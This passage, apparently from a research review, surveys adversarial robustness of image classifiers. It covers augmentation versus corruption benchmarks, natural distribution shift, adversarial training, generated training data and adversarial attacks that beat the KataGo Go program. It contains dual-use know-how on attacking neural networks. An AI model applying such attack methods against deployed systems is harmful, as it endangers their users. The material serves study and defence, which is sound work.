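Ordinary networks use fine detail because it helps them classify images. Yin and colleagues removed so much of the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures that people could see almost nothing in them, yet networks trained and tested on these pictures still reached over 50% accuracy. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that some of the patterns an attacker exploits do predict the label.

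### Augmentations help against damage that looks like them

A corruption benchmark is supposed to test damage that the network did not train on, so researchers remove from their augmentation any operation that the benchmark also contains. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this is not enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid copies of each image, using a different transformation for each network, and tested them on motion blur. None had trained on blur itself, but slightly shifted copies of an image look like a blurred image when overlaid. The networks trained on geometric transformations did much better than the baseline, and those trained on colour changes did not.

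To measure this likeness, Mintun and colleagues represent each transformation $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of an ordinary network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of 100,000 transformations drawn from the method:

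$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|.$$

They take the closest draw instead of the average one because networks learn well from rare examples. In a test with impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

Mintun and colleagues combined nine basic transformations in all 512 possible ways and trained a network on each combination. The networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the error and the distance between the corruption and the training transformations had a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

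They then built a new benchmark from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that the new benchmark was about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network trained with default augmentation.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
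| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over the default shrank from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new set, because it resembles the noise in ImageNet-C but little in the new set. AugMix is broader, and its advantage shrank less, from 8.9 points to 5.3. Five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, which is evidence that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

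If likeness is what matters, random transformations should also help little against computed attacks, which rarely resemble them.

### From synthetic to natural shift

To compare robustness under natural shift, one has to separate it from accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is more accurate on both, but the shift costs it 14 points instead of 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore ask whether a model does better on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 standard ImageNet models, giving the expected accuracy on the shifted set for each accuracy on the standard set. A model's effective robustness is its height above the curve:

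$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

A method could raise $\rho$ just by lowering the model's accuracy on standard images, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set that the method causes. A useful method should raise both $\rho$ and relative robustness.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models. Its natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied positions and rooms. People do about equally well on the original test set and ImageNetV2, so a perfectly robust classifier should too.

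Standard models followed the curve almost exactly on ImageNetV2, and most methods designed to improve robustness did not raise a model above it. Among models that used such methods or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and robustness to PGD attacks accounts for almost none.

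Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One large network trained on 300 million extra images reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but another network trained on the same collection gained nothing. When the researchers trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, the number of images or classes changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so dataset size alone may not be what matters.

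Two shifts did not fit the pattern. One used short stretches of video in which a person would see almost no difference between frames. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame within ten frames of a reference frame, which makes the test a kind of attack that uses only real images. On two video data sets, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. However, they started from lower accuracy, and their relative robustness was negative on both sets (−8.5 and −0.7 points for one common design). On one of the sets, networks without adversarial training did better even on the worst frames.

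The other exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above the curve and 5.7 points above its ordinary counterpart. DeepAugment combined with AugMix scored 11.2 points above the curve.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that a synthetic transformation should help on real images that differ from the training data in a similar way. This may explain why augmentation helps on one natural test but not on another. DeepAugment distorts texture and colour, as paintings do, but none of its distortions resemble a photo of a chair lying on its side in a kitchen.

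### New backgrounds and drawings

Later networks show the same split. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tests 55 ImageNet models on ten test sets and concludes that adversarial and natural robustness trade off within any one network design. The results for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, suggest a narrower conclusion. One version was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and another was pre-trained on 14 million images.

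| Test set | Ordinary | Pre-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 84.3% | 86.6% | 78.1% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 74.2% | 77.1% | 66.2% |
| ObjectNet (new backgrounds and angles) | 27.1% | 30.6% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet-V (difficult viewpoints) | 22.0% | 27.3% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs an older network got wrong) | 41.3% | 59.8% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 53.5% | 64.2% | 59.4% |
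| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.1% | 49.9% | 45.1% |

Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy by 6 points on standard photographs and by 9 on ObjectNet, where accuracy was much lower to begin with, but improved it on renditions and sketches. Liu and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet for all seven and raised it on ImageNet-R for six. Results on sketches were mixed.

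A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape and less on texture. A drawing of a dog, for example, keeps the outline but loses the fur. Hesse and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ordinary networks based 29% of their decisions on shape, compared with 72% for adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks could recognise images from lower frequencies alone, which agrees with Yin's analysis.

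Relying on shape does not help a network recognize an object from an unfamiliar angle, because the object's outline changes with the angle. It also does not stop the network from using shapes in the background.

### Why resisting attacks can mean relying on the background

A background is a nuisance feature, since moving a cow from a field to a beach does not change its label. If most cows in the training data stand in fields, the field is also a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but is not part of what the label means. Core features determine the label.

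One might expect adversarial training to discourage the use of spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* shows with a linear model how it can do the opposite. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of normally distributed features, with weights $\theta$. The true value depends only on the core features, plus some noise, but the spurious features correlate with them. Against an attacker who can change the input by $\epsilon$ in the ℓp norm, the expected squared error is

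$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1,$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The attacker can shift the prediction by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so adversarial training favours weights for which this norm is small.

Suppose a core and a spurious feature have the same scale and are almost perfectly correlated. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, and without an attack it predicts about equally well either way. Under attack the choice matters:

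| Attacker's limit | Shift with core feature only | Shift with weight on both |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\,\epsilon$ |
| ℓ2 | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ |
| ℓ∞ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

When a model uses the spurious feature as well as the core one, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker must divide the allowed change between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weight gives no protection unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If it varies three times as much as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the model's output only a third as far.

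The experiments used twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two network sizes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five attack limits for each. Their accuracy on corrupted photographs kept pace with their accuracy on clean ones. Corruption leaves the background in place, whereas ObjectNet changes both the background and the viewpoint. The networks did worse on ObjectNet than their clean accuracy would predict, but we can't tell from this result which change caused the loss.

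ImageNet-9 is an artificial data set of objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a network depends on the background. This difference was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit and five of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ limit. The larger network trained with the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

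The other set, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear in their usual habitat. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. All ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat than the ordinary networks did, as did six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks.

The remaining tests added noise to either the object or its background. As the ℓ2 attack limit in training rose, noise on the object mattered less relative to noise on the background in both data sets. For ℓ∞ training, this happened in only one. The linear model predicts the stronger and more consistent effect of ℓ2 training, although a photograph's background is not a single feature with a known scale.

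A further experiment tested how adding a spurious feature affects a network's resistance to attack. The researchers tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes slightly red and most in the other five slightly green. An ordinarily trained network was more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. Random colour augmentation would make the tint useless for predicting the class. It could therefore improve a network's accuracy on images with different tints but make the network easier to attack on images with the original tints.

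### When adversarial perturbations help under shift

The conflict is not inevitable, even in simple models. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, each normally distributed around one of two centres. The core feature always matches the label. The spurious feature matches it in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples but only half of the test examples, so a classifier that relies on the spurious feature loses accuracy at test time.

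Ordinary adversarial training is difficult to analyse because the attack changes with the model. Wang and colleagues instead train a classifier on clean data, perturb every training example once against that classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They then compare the two classifiers on the balanced test data.

With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier often did better when the training data were only moderately biased. When the bias was strong, it did better only if the core feature was easier to separate into classes than the spurious one. If the bias was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations made the classifier worse under shift. ℓ2 perturbations did not reliably help under any conditions.

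A rough calculation suggests why moderate bias matters. Suppose both features have strength 1 and the core feature always points toward the correct label, so it averages 1 in that direction. If the spurious feature matches the label in 60% of examples and opposes it in 40%, it averages only 0.2. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves both features by 0.1 away from the correct label removes a tenth of the core signal but half of the spurious one, so a classifier trained on such perturbations gains less from the spurious feature. If the spurious feature matches in 95% of examples, it averages 0.9, and the same perturbation removes only 11% of it. An ℓ2 attacker makes the largest change to the feature that the classifier weights most heavily. With moderate bias this is the core feature, so the core feature loses its advantage.

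Standard adversarial training gave similar results to the two-stage method, but only on artificial data with two features. Nobody has a good way to measure how separable the background of a photograph is, so the theory cannot yet predict what adversarial training will do on a real data set. It may explain why only about half of the ℓ∞-trained networks in the background tests relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

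### Large pretrained models

Models trained on web images and their captions are the clearest example of models that cope with natural distribution shift but don't resist attack. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of these vision-language models, including OpenAI's CLIP, with ordinary classifiers built on the same kinds of image network. A vision-language model can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each picture with the names of the 1,000 classes and picking the closest match.

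The table gives averages for matched groups of models. The shift and attack scores are shares of each model's accuracy on clean images.

| Change in training | Number compared | Clean accuracy | Shift score | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → vision-language | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Ordinary → self-supervised, then fine-tuned throughout | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.24 |
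| Ordinary → self-supervised, only the last layer trained on labels | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Transformers: ImageNet → a larger labelled collection | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| Ordinary → adversarial | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.12 → 0.52 |

Self-supervised models first learn from images without labels. Training the whole network on ImageNet afterwards improved its scores under both attack and distribution shift, whereas training only the last layer halved its score under attack and hardly changed its score under shift. Whether pre-training helps against attack thus depends on how the model is adapted afterwards, and its effect did not come close to that of adversarial training in any of these cases.

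The vision-language models' shift score of 1.00 is high, but it does not mean that they lose no accuracy under shift. The score combines five test sets, including renditions, sketches and photographs with altered textures, and some of these have fewer classes than ImageNet, which makes guessing right easier. None of the five sets tests new backgrounds or viewpoints, as ObjectNet does. The web images used in training probably also included many drawings and paintings. This cannot fully explain the score, because vision-language models also did better than other models trained on similarly large collections.

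The fall in their attack score was significant only at a loose threshold ($p < 0.2$), whereas the rise in their shift score met the usual one ($p < 0.05$). The attack score is also lenient, because it is the geometric mean of accuracy under a one-step attack and under PGD. A model that kept 40% of its accuracy under the one-step attack and 1% under PGD would score 0.06, six times its PGD result. However, Hesse and colleagues checked their measure against AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions. The safest reading is that training on captions greatly improved performance on unusual renditions and gave no protection against attack. Commercial systems released since then may behave differently.

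Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between shift and attack scores, just as they had found none between corruption and attack scores. Even the five models they rated best overall, all trained partly without labels, had attack scores of 0.21 to 0.28, far below their shift scores of 0.74 to 0.86. Of these five, a transformer called EVA02-B/14 had the highest shift score but the lowest attack score.

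## What does augmentation add to adversarial training?

Adversarial training protects a classifier against pixel attacks far better than random augmentation does, but it needs more data than ordinary training. The two methods are easy to combine, because the training program can transform an image at random and then attack the transformed copy. On CIFAR-10, well-chosen transformations add a few points of robust accuracy to adversarial training, largely by making it harder for the network to memorise its training images.

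### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The peak often comes soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). They call this robust overfitting. An ordinary network can usually train for as long as one likes without getting worse on test images.

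| Data set | ℓ∞ limit | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best under attack on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, a thousand such images were enough to recover almost all the lost robustness. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, a later method that had seemed clearly better.

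Overfitting of this kind suggests a shortage of data. In adversarial training, the network must correctly classify every point in a small region around each image, and a large network can learn 50,000 such regions without learning a rule that holds around new images. More images should therefore help. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, the peak for a smaller CIFAR-10 network rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

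Cutout and Mixup failed to match early stopping in adversarial training. At the end of training, they gave 51.2% and 50.9% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% from early stopping alone. Weak settings did not prevent the overfitting, and strong ones made the task so hard that the network could not fit even the training images well.

### Stronger augmentation, lower robust accuracy

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested colour changes on CIFAR-10. Their standard recipe of small shifts and flips gave 50.80% robust accuracy. Turning one image in five grey raised this to 51.49%. Adding random colour jitter as well lowered it, unevenly, to 49.51% at the strongest setting. Ten repeats of the standard recipe varied by about 0.2 points, so the overall drop is probably real, though the small changes between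 settings may not be. AutoAugment, AugMix and RandAugment also did worse than the standard recipe, with RandAugment at 47.37%.

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, offer two reasons why augmentations that help ordinary training fail in adversarial training. First, adversarial training already uses much of a network's capacity, so a small network has little left for learning distorted images. Second, attacks work on pixel values, which an augmentation can change a lot without changing what the image shows. A recoloured horse is still plainly a horse, but the perturbations PGD computes for it differ a lot from those it computes for the original. The network is then trained on attacks unlike those used on test images.

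They also tested subsets of AutoAugment's operations. Removing shear, rotation and translation raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 48.11% to 48.80%, and its accuracy on unaltered images from 82.54% to 83.70%. A network trained only with crops and flips still had higher robust accuracy, at 50.00%. Changing brightness alone gave 46.42%.

Their remedy is to train on a lightly and a heavily augmented copy of each image, with separate normalisation layers for the two. These layers rescale the network's internal signals using the signals' typical mean and spread, which differ between natural and heavily recoloured images. At test time the network uses the layers from the lightly augmented copies. With two heavily augmented copies per image, robust accuracy rose to 51.71% and clean accuracy rose from 82.41% to 85.99%. With three such copies, sharing one set of normalisation layers cut robust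 accuracy from 51.81% to 43.57%. Heavy augmentation therefore helps only if the network can keep its effects on low-level statistics separate.

### Averaging the network's weights

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found another way to make augmentation pay. During training, the program keeps a second set of parameters $\theta'$, a running average of the network's parameters $\theta$. After each update it computes

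$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta,$$

and at test time it uses $\theta'$. With $\tau = 0.999$ the average reaches back over roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size they used.

Averaging parameters works somewhat like taking a vote among the networks that training passes through. The two would be equivalent if a network's output were linear in its parameters, and Rebuffi and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks are close enough to linear for the comparison to hold. A vote helps if the networks are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Three snapshots from a CutMix run had nearly the same total robust accuracy, but on 10,000 test images, each made on average 888 errors that neither of the others made.

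Robust overfitting makes later snapshots worse than earlier ones, which weakens their average. An augmentation can therefore improve the average by keeping robust accuracy from falling after its peak, even if it doesn't raise the peak. The table gives robust accuracy for a network with 36 million parameters under a mixture of strong attacks at 8/255. The CutMix figure without averaging is derived from a separate test with pairs of networks.

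| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix alone was no better than random crops, which is consistent with the earlier failures. Averaging added less than a point to random crops but about five points to CutMix. The network trained without augmentation (top row) gained 7.5 points from averaging, which fits the explanation less well, because that network should overfit most and gain least. Averaging must therefore also help in some other way.

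CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a 267-million-parameter network from 57.14% to 60.07%. The networks trained with and without CutMix both used averaging, so the 2.93-point gain is what CutMix added on top of averaging. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255, the gain was 2.16 points.

#### Why CutMix did best

CutMix preserves fine detail within each part of the combined image, while Mixup's blending disturbs detail throughout. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training requires images with undisturbed detail. Mixup added only about a point, and it worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the original images. CutMix and Cutout worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover about 40% of a CIFAR-10 image.

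Tests of single operations roughly support the same conclusion. Inverting an image's colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points relative to the median operation, and strongly reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by about 4. Most other differences were around one point, which chance alone could produce with a validation set of only 1,024 images.

The effect of CutMix also depends on the data and the network. On SVHN it added only half a point, probably because many of the images contain several digits and a pasted patch can make the label wrong. On a ResNet-18 it raised robust accuracy by 1.76 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.55 points. With a different training recipe, Addepalli and colleagues got only 41.57% from CutMix on a ResNet-18, far below crops and flips.

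The benefit shrinks when more real data is available. With 500,000 additional images, CutMix improved the large network by 0.68 points and made the smaller one about a point worse. One would expect this if augmentation mainly makes up for missing data.

### Hardness and diversity

Weight averaging turns out not to be essential. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, improved adversarial training by changing only the augmentation. They separated two properties that earlier studies had varied together. To measure how hard a transformation makes the task, they took a network adversarially trained without augmentation and computed

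$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the transformed test images}}.$$

The network scored 46.93% on the original images, about 35% when they were rotated by 12 degrees (a hardness of 1.34), and about 15% when they were rotated by 31 degrees (a hardness of 3.1). Diversity is how much the transformation varies from one use to the next. For example, blanking out a patch at a random place is more diverse than always blanking out a patch of the same size at the same place.

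Harder transformations reduced robust overfitting, but accuracy on clean images soon began to fall, and beyond some point robust accuracy fell too. More diversity at the same hardness generally improved both accuracies. The best hardness depended on the network's capacity. For Cutout, the best patch was 8 pixels wide for a narrow network and 20 for a ResNet-18, so a setting copied from one study could easily fail in another.

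They then designed IDBH, a scheme that maximises diversity and tunes hardness. It flips the image, crops it and moves the cropped part to a random position, changes its colour or shape, and erases a random patch. The table compares IDBH with other augmentations on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, without weight averaging.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, end of training |
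|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| IDBH | 50.74% | 49.99% |

The training program picked the best version using test images, which slightly inflates the scores in the middle column. The last column is unaffected, and IDBH's score there is 1.78 points higher than that of even the best version trained with crops and flips. On a larger network, IDBH combined with weight averaging and a method that also perturbs the weights during training reached 58.16%.

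The AutoAugment row settles an earlier disagreement about how much AutoAugment improves robustness. Tack and colleagues reported in 2022 that it eliminated robust overfitting and greatly improved robustness. Li and Spratling saw the same improvement when they tested with ten steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, AutoAugment still largely prevented robust overfitting, but its final robust accuracy was only half a point higher than that of crops and flips with early stopping. On the narrower network, it was almost two points lower. Most of the apparent gain came from the network becoming harder for PGD to attack, without becoming much more robust to AutoAttack.

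### Generated training images

A generative model can supply new pictures, whereas transformed copies only vary what is already in a picture. Adversarial training can attack the generated pictures like real ones. The idea grew out of work with additional real images. Gowal and colleagues added unlabelled pictures from a large web collection, starting with those that a classifier rated most similar to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 50.80% with no extra images, 57.29% with 200,000 and 59.12% with 500,000. It fell to 58.89% with a million, perhaps because the later pictures were less relevant.

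In 2021 Gowal's team replaced such pictures with generated ones. Zekai Wang's team used better diffusion models in 2023 and released sets of up to 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images. As Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, this recipe uses no additional real data to train the diffusion model. The generated pictures therefore carry no information from outside the original training set. They probably help by giving the classifier too many different examples to memorise, as augmentation is also meant to do.

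Brian Bartoldson's team took this much further in 2024. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, the team trained on 300 million generated images, or 6,000 for every real one. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and produced 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a slightly better top figure. It covers 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model, which uses MeanSparse, reached 75.28% under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best undefended classifier. None of the CIFAR-10 models is newer than 2024. For ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, a chart caption gives a range of 26% to 64%. The same chart's CIFAR-10 figures conflict with the text, so the ImageNet record is best read as roughly 60% to 64%.

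More data and computing power are unlikely to close the remaining gap. The curve that Bartoldson's team fitted to their results levels off near 90%, and *Lipschitz Thinking* estimates that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times what the 74% model used. The curve levels off below 100% partly because some of the attacked images fool people too, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes. A change of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the correct label of an image as small as those in CIFAR-10.

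### Searching for the worst transformation

All these methods draw the transformation at random and search only for the worst pixel change. One can also search for the worst transformation by maximizing the loss over its settings. Training on the worst of ten random rotations is a rough version of this.

AugMax (Haotao Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds on AugMix. It picks the operations at random, as AugMix does, but uses gradient steps to find the blend of the altered copies that the classifier handles worst. AdversarialAugment, or AdA (Calian and colleagues, 2021), passes each picture through a second network that normally reproduces its input, and searches for small changes to that network's parameters that make the output as hard as possible to classify.

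The range of image changes a method can search matters as much as the search itself. AugMax adjusts only a few blending weights per image, so the classifier trains on harder blends but never on most of the pixel changes an ℓ∞ attacker can make. AdA adjusts far more parameters and can damage images in a much wider range of ways.

Harder transformations are not always better with PGD, either. In Li and Spratling's adversarial training experiments, more diverse augmentation helped, but augmentation that was too hard lowered both clean and robust accuracy. They point out that the AugMax work, by contrast, concluded that ordinary training benefits from augmentation that is both harder and more diverse.

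### The same augmentation with and without the attack

Crops and flips are standard on CIFAR-10, so one can keep them fixed and see what training on worst-case pixel changes adds. Kamath and colleagues trained an ordinary network with crops and flips, and it kept 0.05% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues used similar augmentation but added a ten-step attack to training, and their network scored 50.80% under stronger attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with an attack but no augmentation, and their network still scored 42.27%. The networks differ, but a gap of 40 or 50 points is far too large for their design to explain.

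CutMix's effect also depends on how the network is trained. In the PixMix experiments, which did not use adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network trained with CutMix was slightly easier to fool than the baseline, even at 2/255. When Rebuffi and colleagues combined adversarial training with weight averaging, CutMix was the best single augmentation they tested at 8/255.

Gowal and colleagues also varied the strength of the search while keeping the augmentation the same.

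| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Even a crude search gives most of the protection, and the gains from extra steps shrink quickly. The extra images add 6 to 8 points in every row, so neither better data nor a better search substitutes for the other. The second step may be less valuable than it looks in comparison with the single-step row, since training with very few steps often produces masked gradients.

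The order of operations matters for the same reason. Rebuffi and colleagues got significantly better results by augmenting images before attacking them. If the attack comes first, pasting a patch over the image destroys part of the perturbation, and the network trains on a weaker attack.

Diffusion models are another comparison because they train on huge numbers of noisy images but no adversarial ones. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of one such model, keeping the noise fixed so that randomness could not make the classifier look more robust than it was. The classifier resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but still needed adversarial training to be competitive. Using the same features as an additional training signal improved adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

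## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Adversarial training is slow because it recomputes its attacks at every step, and researchers usually test it with the same perturbation family they used in training. Many defenders have only a collection of attacks that worked in the past. Training on those attacks generally stops them, and in some experiments it also partly protects against unfamiliar ones. But when researchers have searched for new attacks on models defended this way, they have usually found them.

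### Stored and recomputed attacks

The least computationally demanding way to use known attacks is to generate an adversarial example for each training image once, store it, and treat it as another augmented copy. However, the stored examples exploit the weaknesses the model had when they were generated, and training then changes the model.

Suppose an input has 100 weak features, each averaging $s$ in the direction of the correct class, and a classifier adds up only the first 50. An attacker who can change every feature by $2s$ moves those 50 to $-s$ and leaves alone the rest, which don't affect the score. If the classifier then trains on stored copies of the attacked inputs, it can fit them by adding up the other 50 features. An average input now scores $50s$ whether it is clean or a stored adversarial example. A new attack on the second 50 features lowers the score to $-50s$, so the classifier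 is as vulnerable as before. If the attacks were recomputed throughout training, switching features would not lower the loss, and the classifier would have to find features that the attacker can't reverse.

Image researchers found early on that networks trained on large one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude from the image literature that training on precomputed or weak perturbations quickly fails against adaptive attacks. They write that only optimising the perturbations during training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

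### A Go program and its attackers

In the board game Go, researchers have measured how often a known attack succeeds and how often the new attacks that followed do. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2023 Tony Wang's team trained a second program to beat it. This attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It won by steering KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges.

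KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of this "cyclic" attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the defended program. The original attacker no longer won any games, but after further training against the defended program, it won 92% of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy. This extra training used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

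They also tried a more thorough defence with nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table gives results for different amounts of search before each move, measured in "visits". More visits make KataGo play better.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
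| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
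| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The gift attack, which does not involve rings, induces KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were new versions of the cyclic one, and people can hardly tell some of them apart. KataGo did not learn a general rule from thousands of examples, although an amateur can learn the defence from a short explanation.

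The nine rounds did help KataGo, which beat all the earlier attackers in the series. The newly trained attacker also almost always lost once KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so faster ways to generate varied attacks might make this kind of training work better. A Go program built on a transformer, a different network design, still lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker.

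### Training against several families at once

A defender who knows several families of perturbations can train an image classifier against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) did this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* by computing one attack from each family for every training image and training on the most damaging one.

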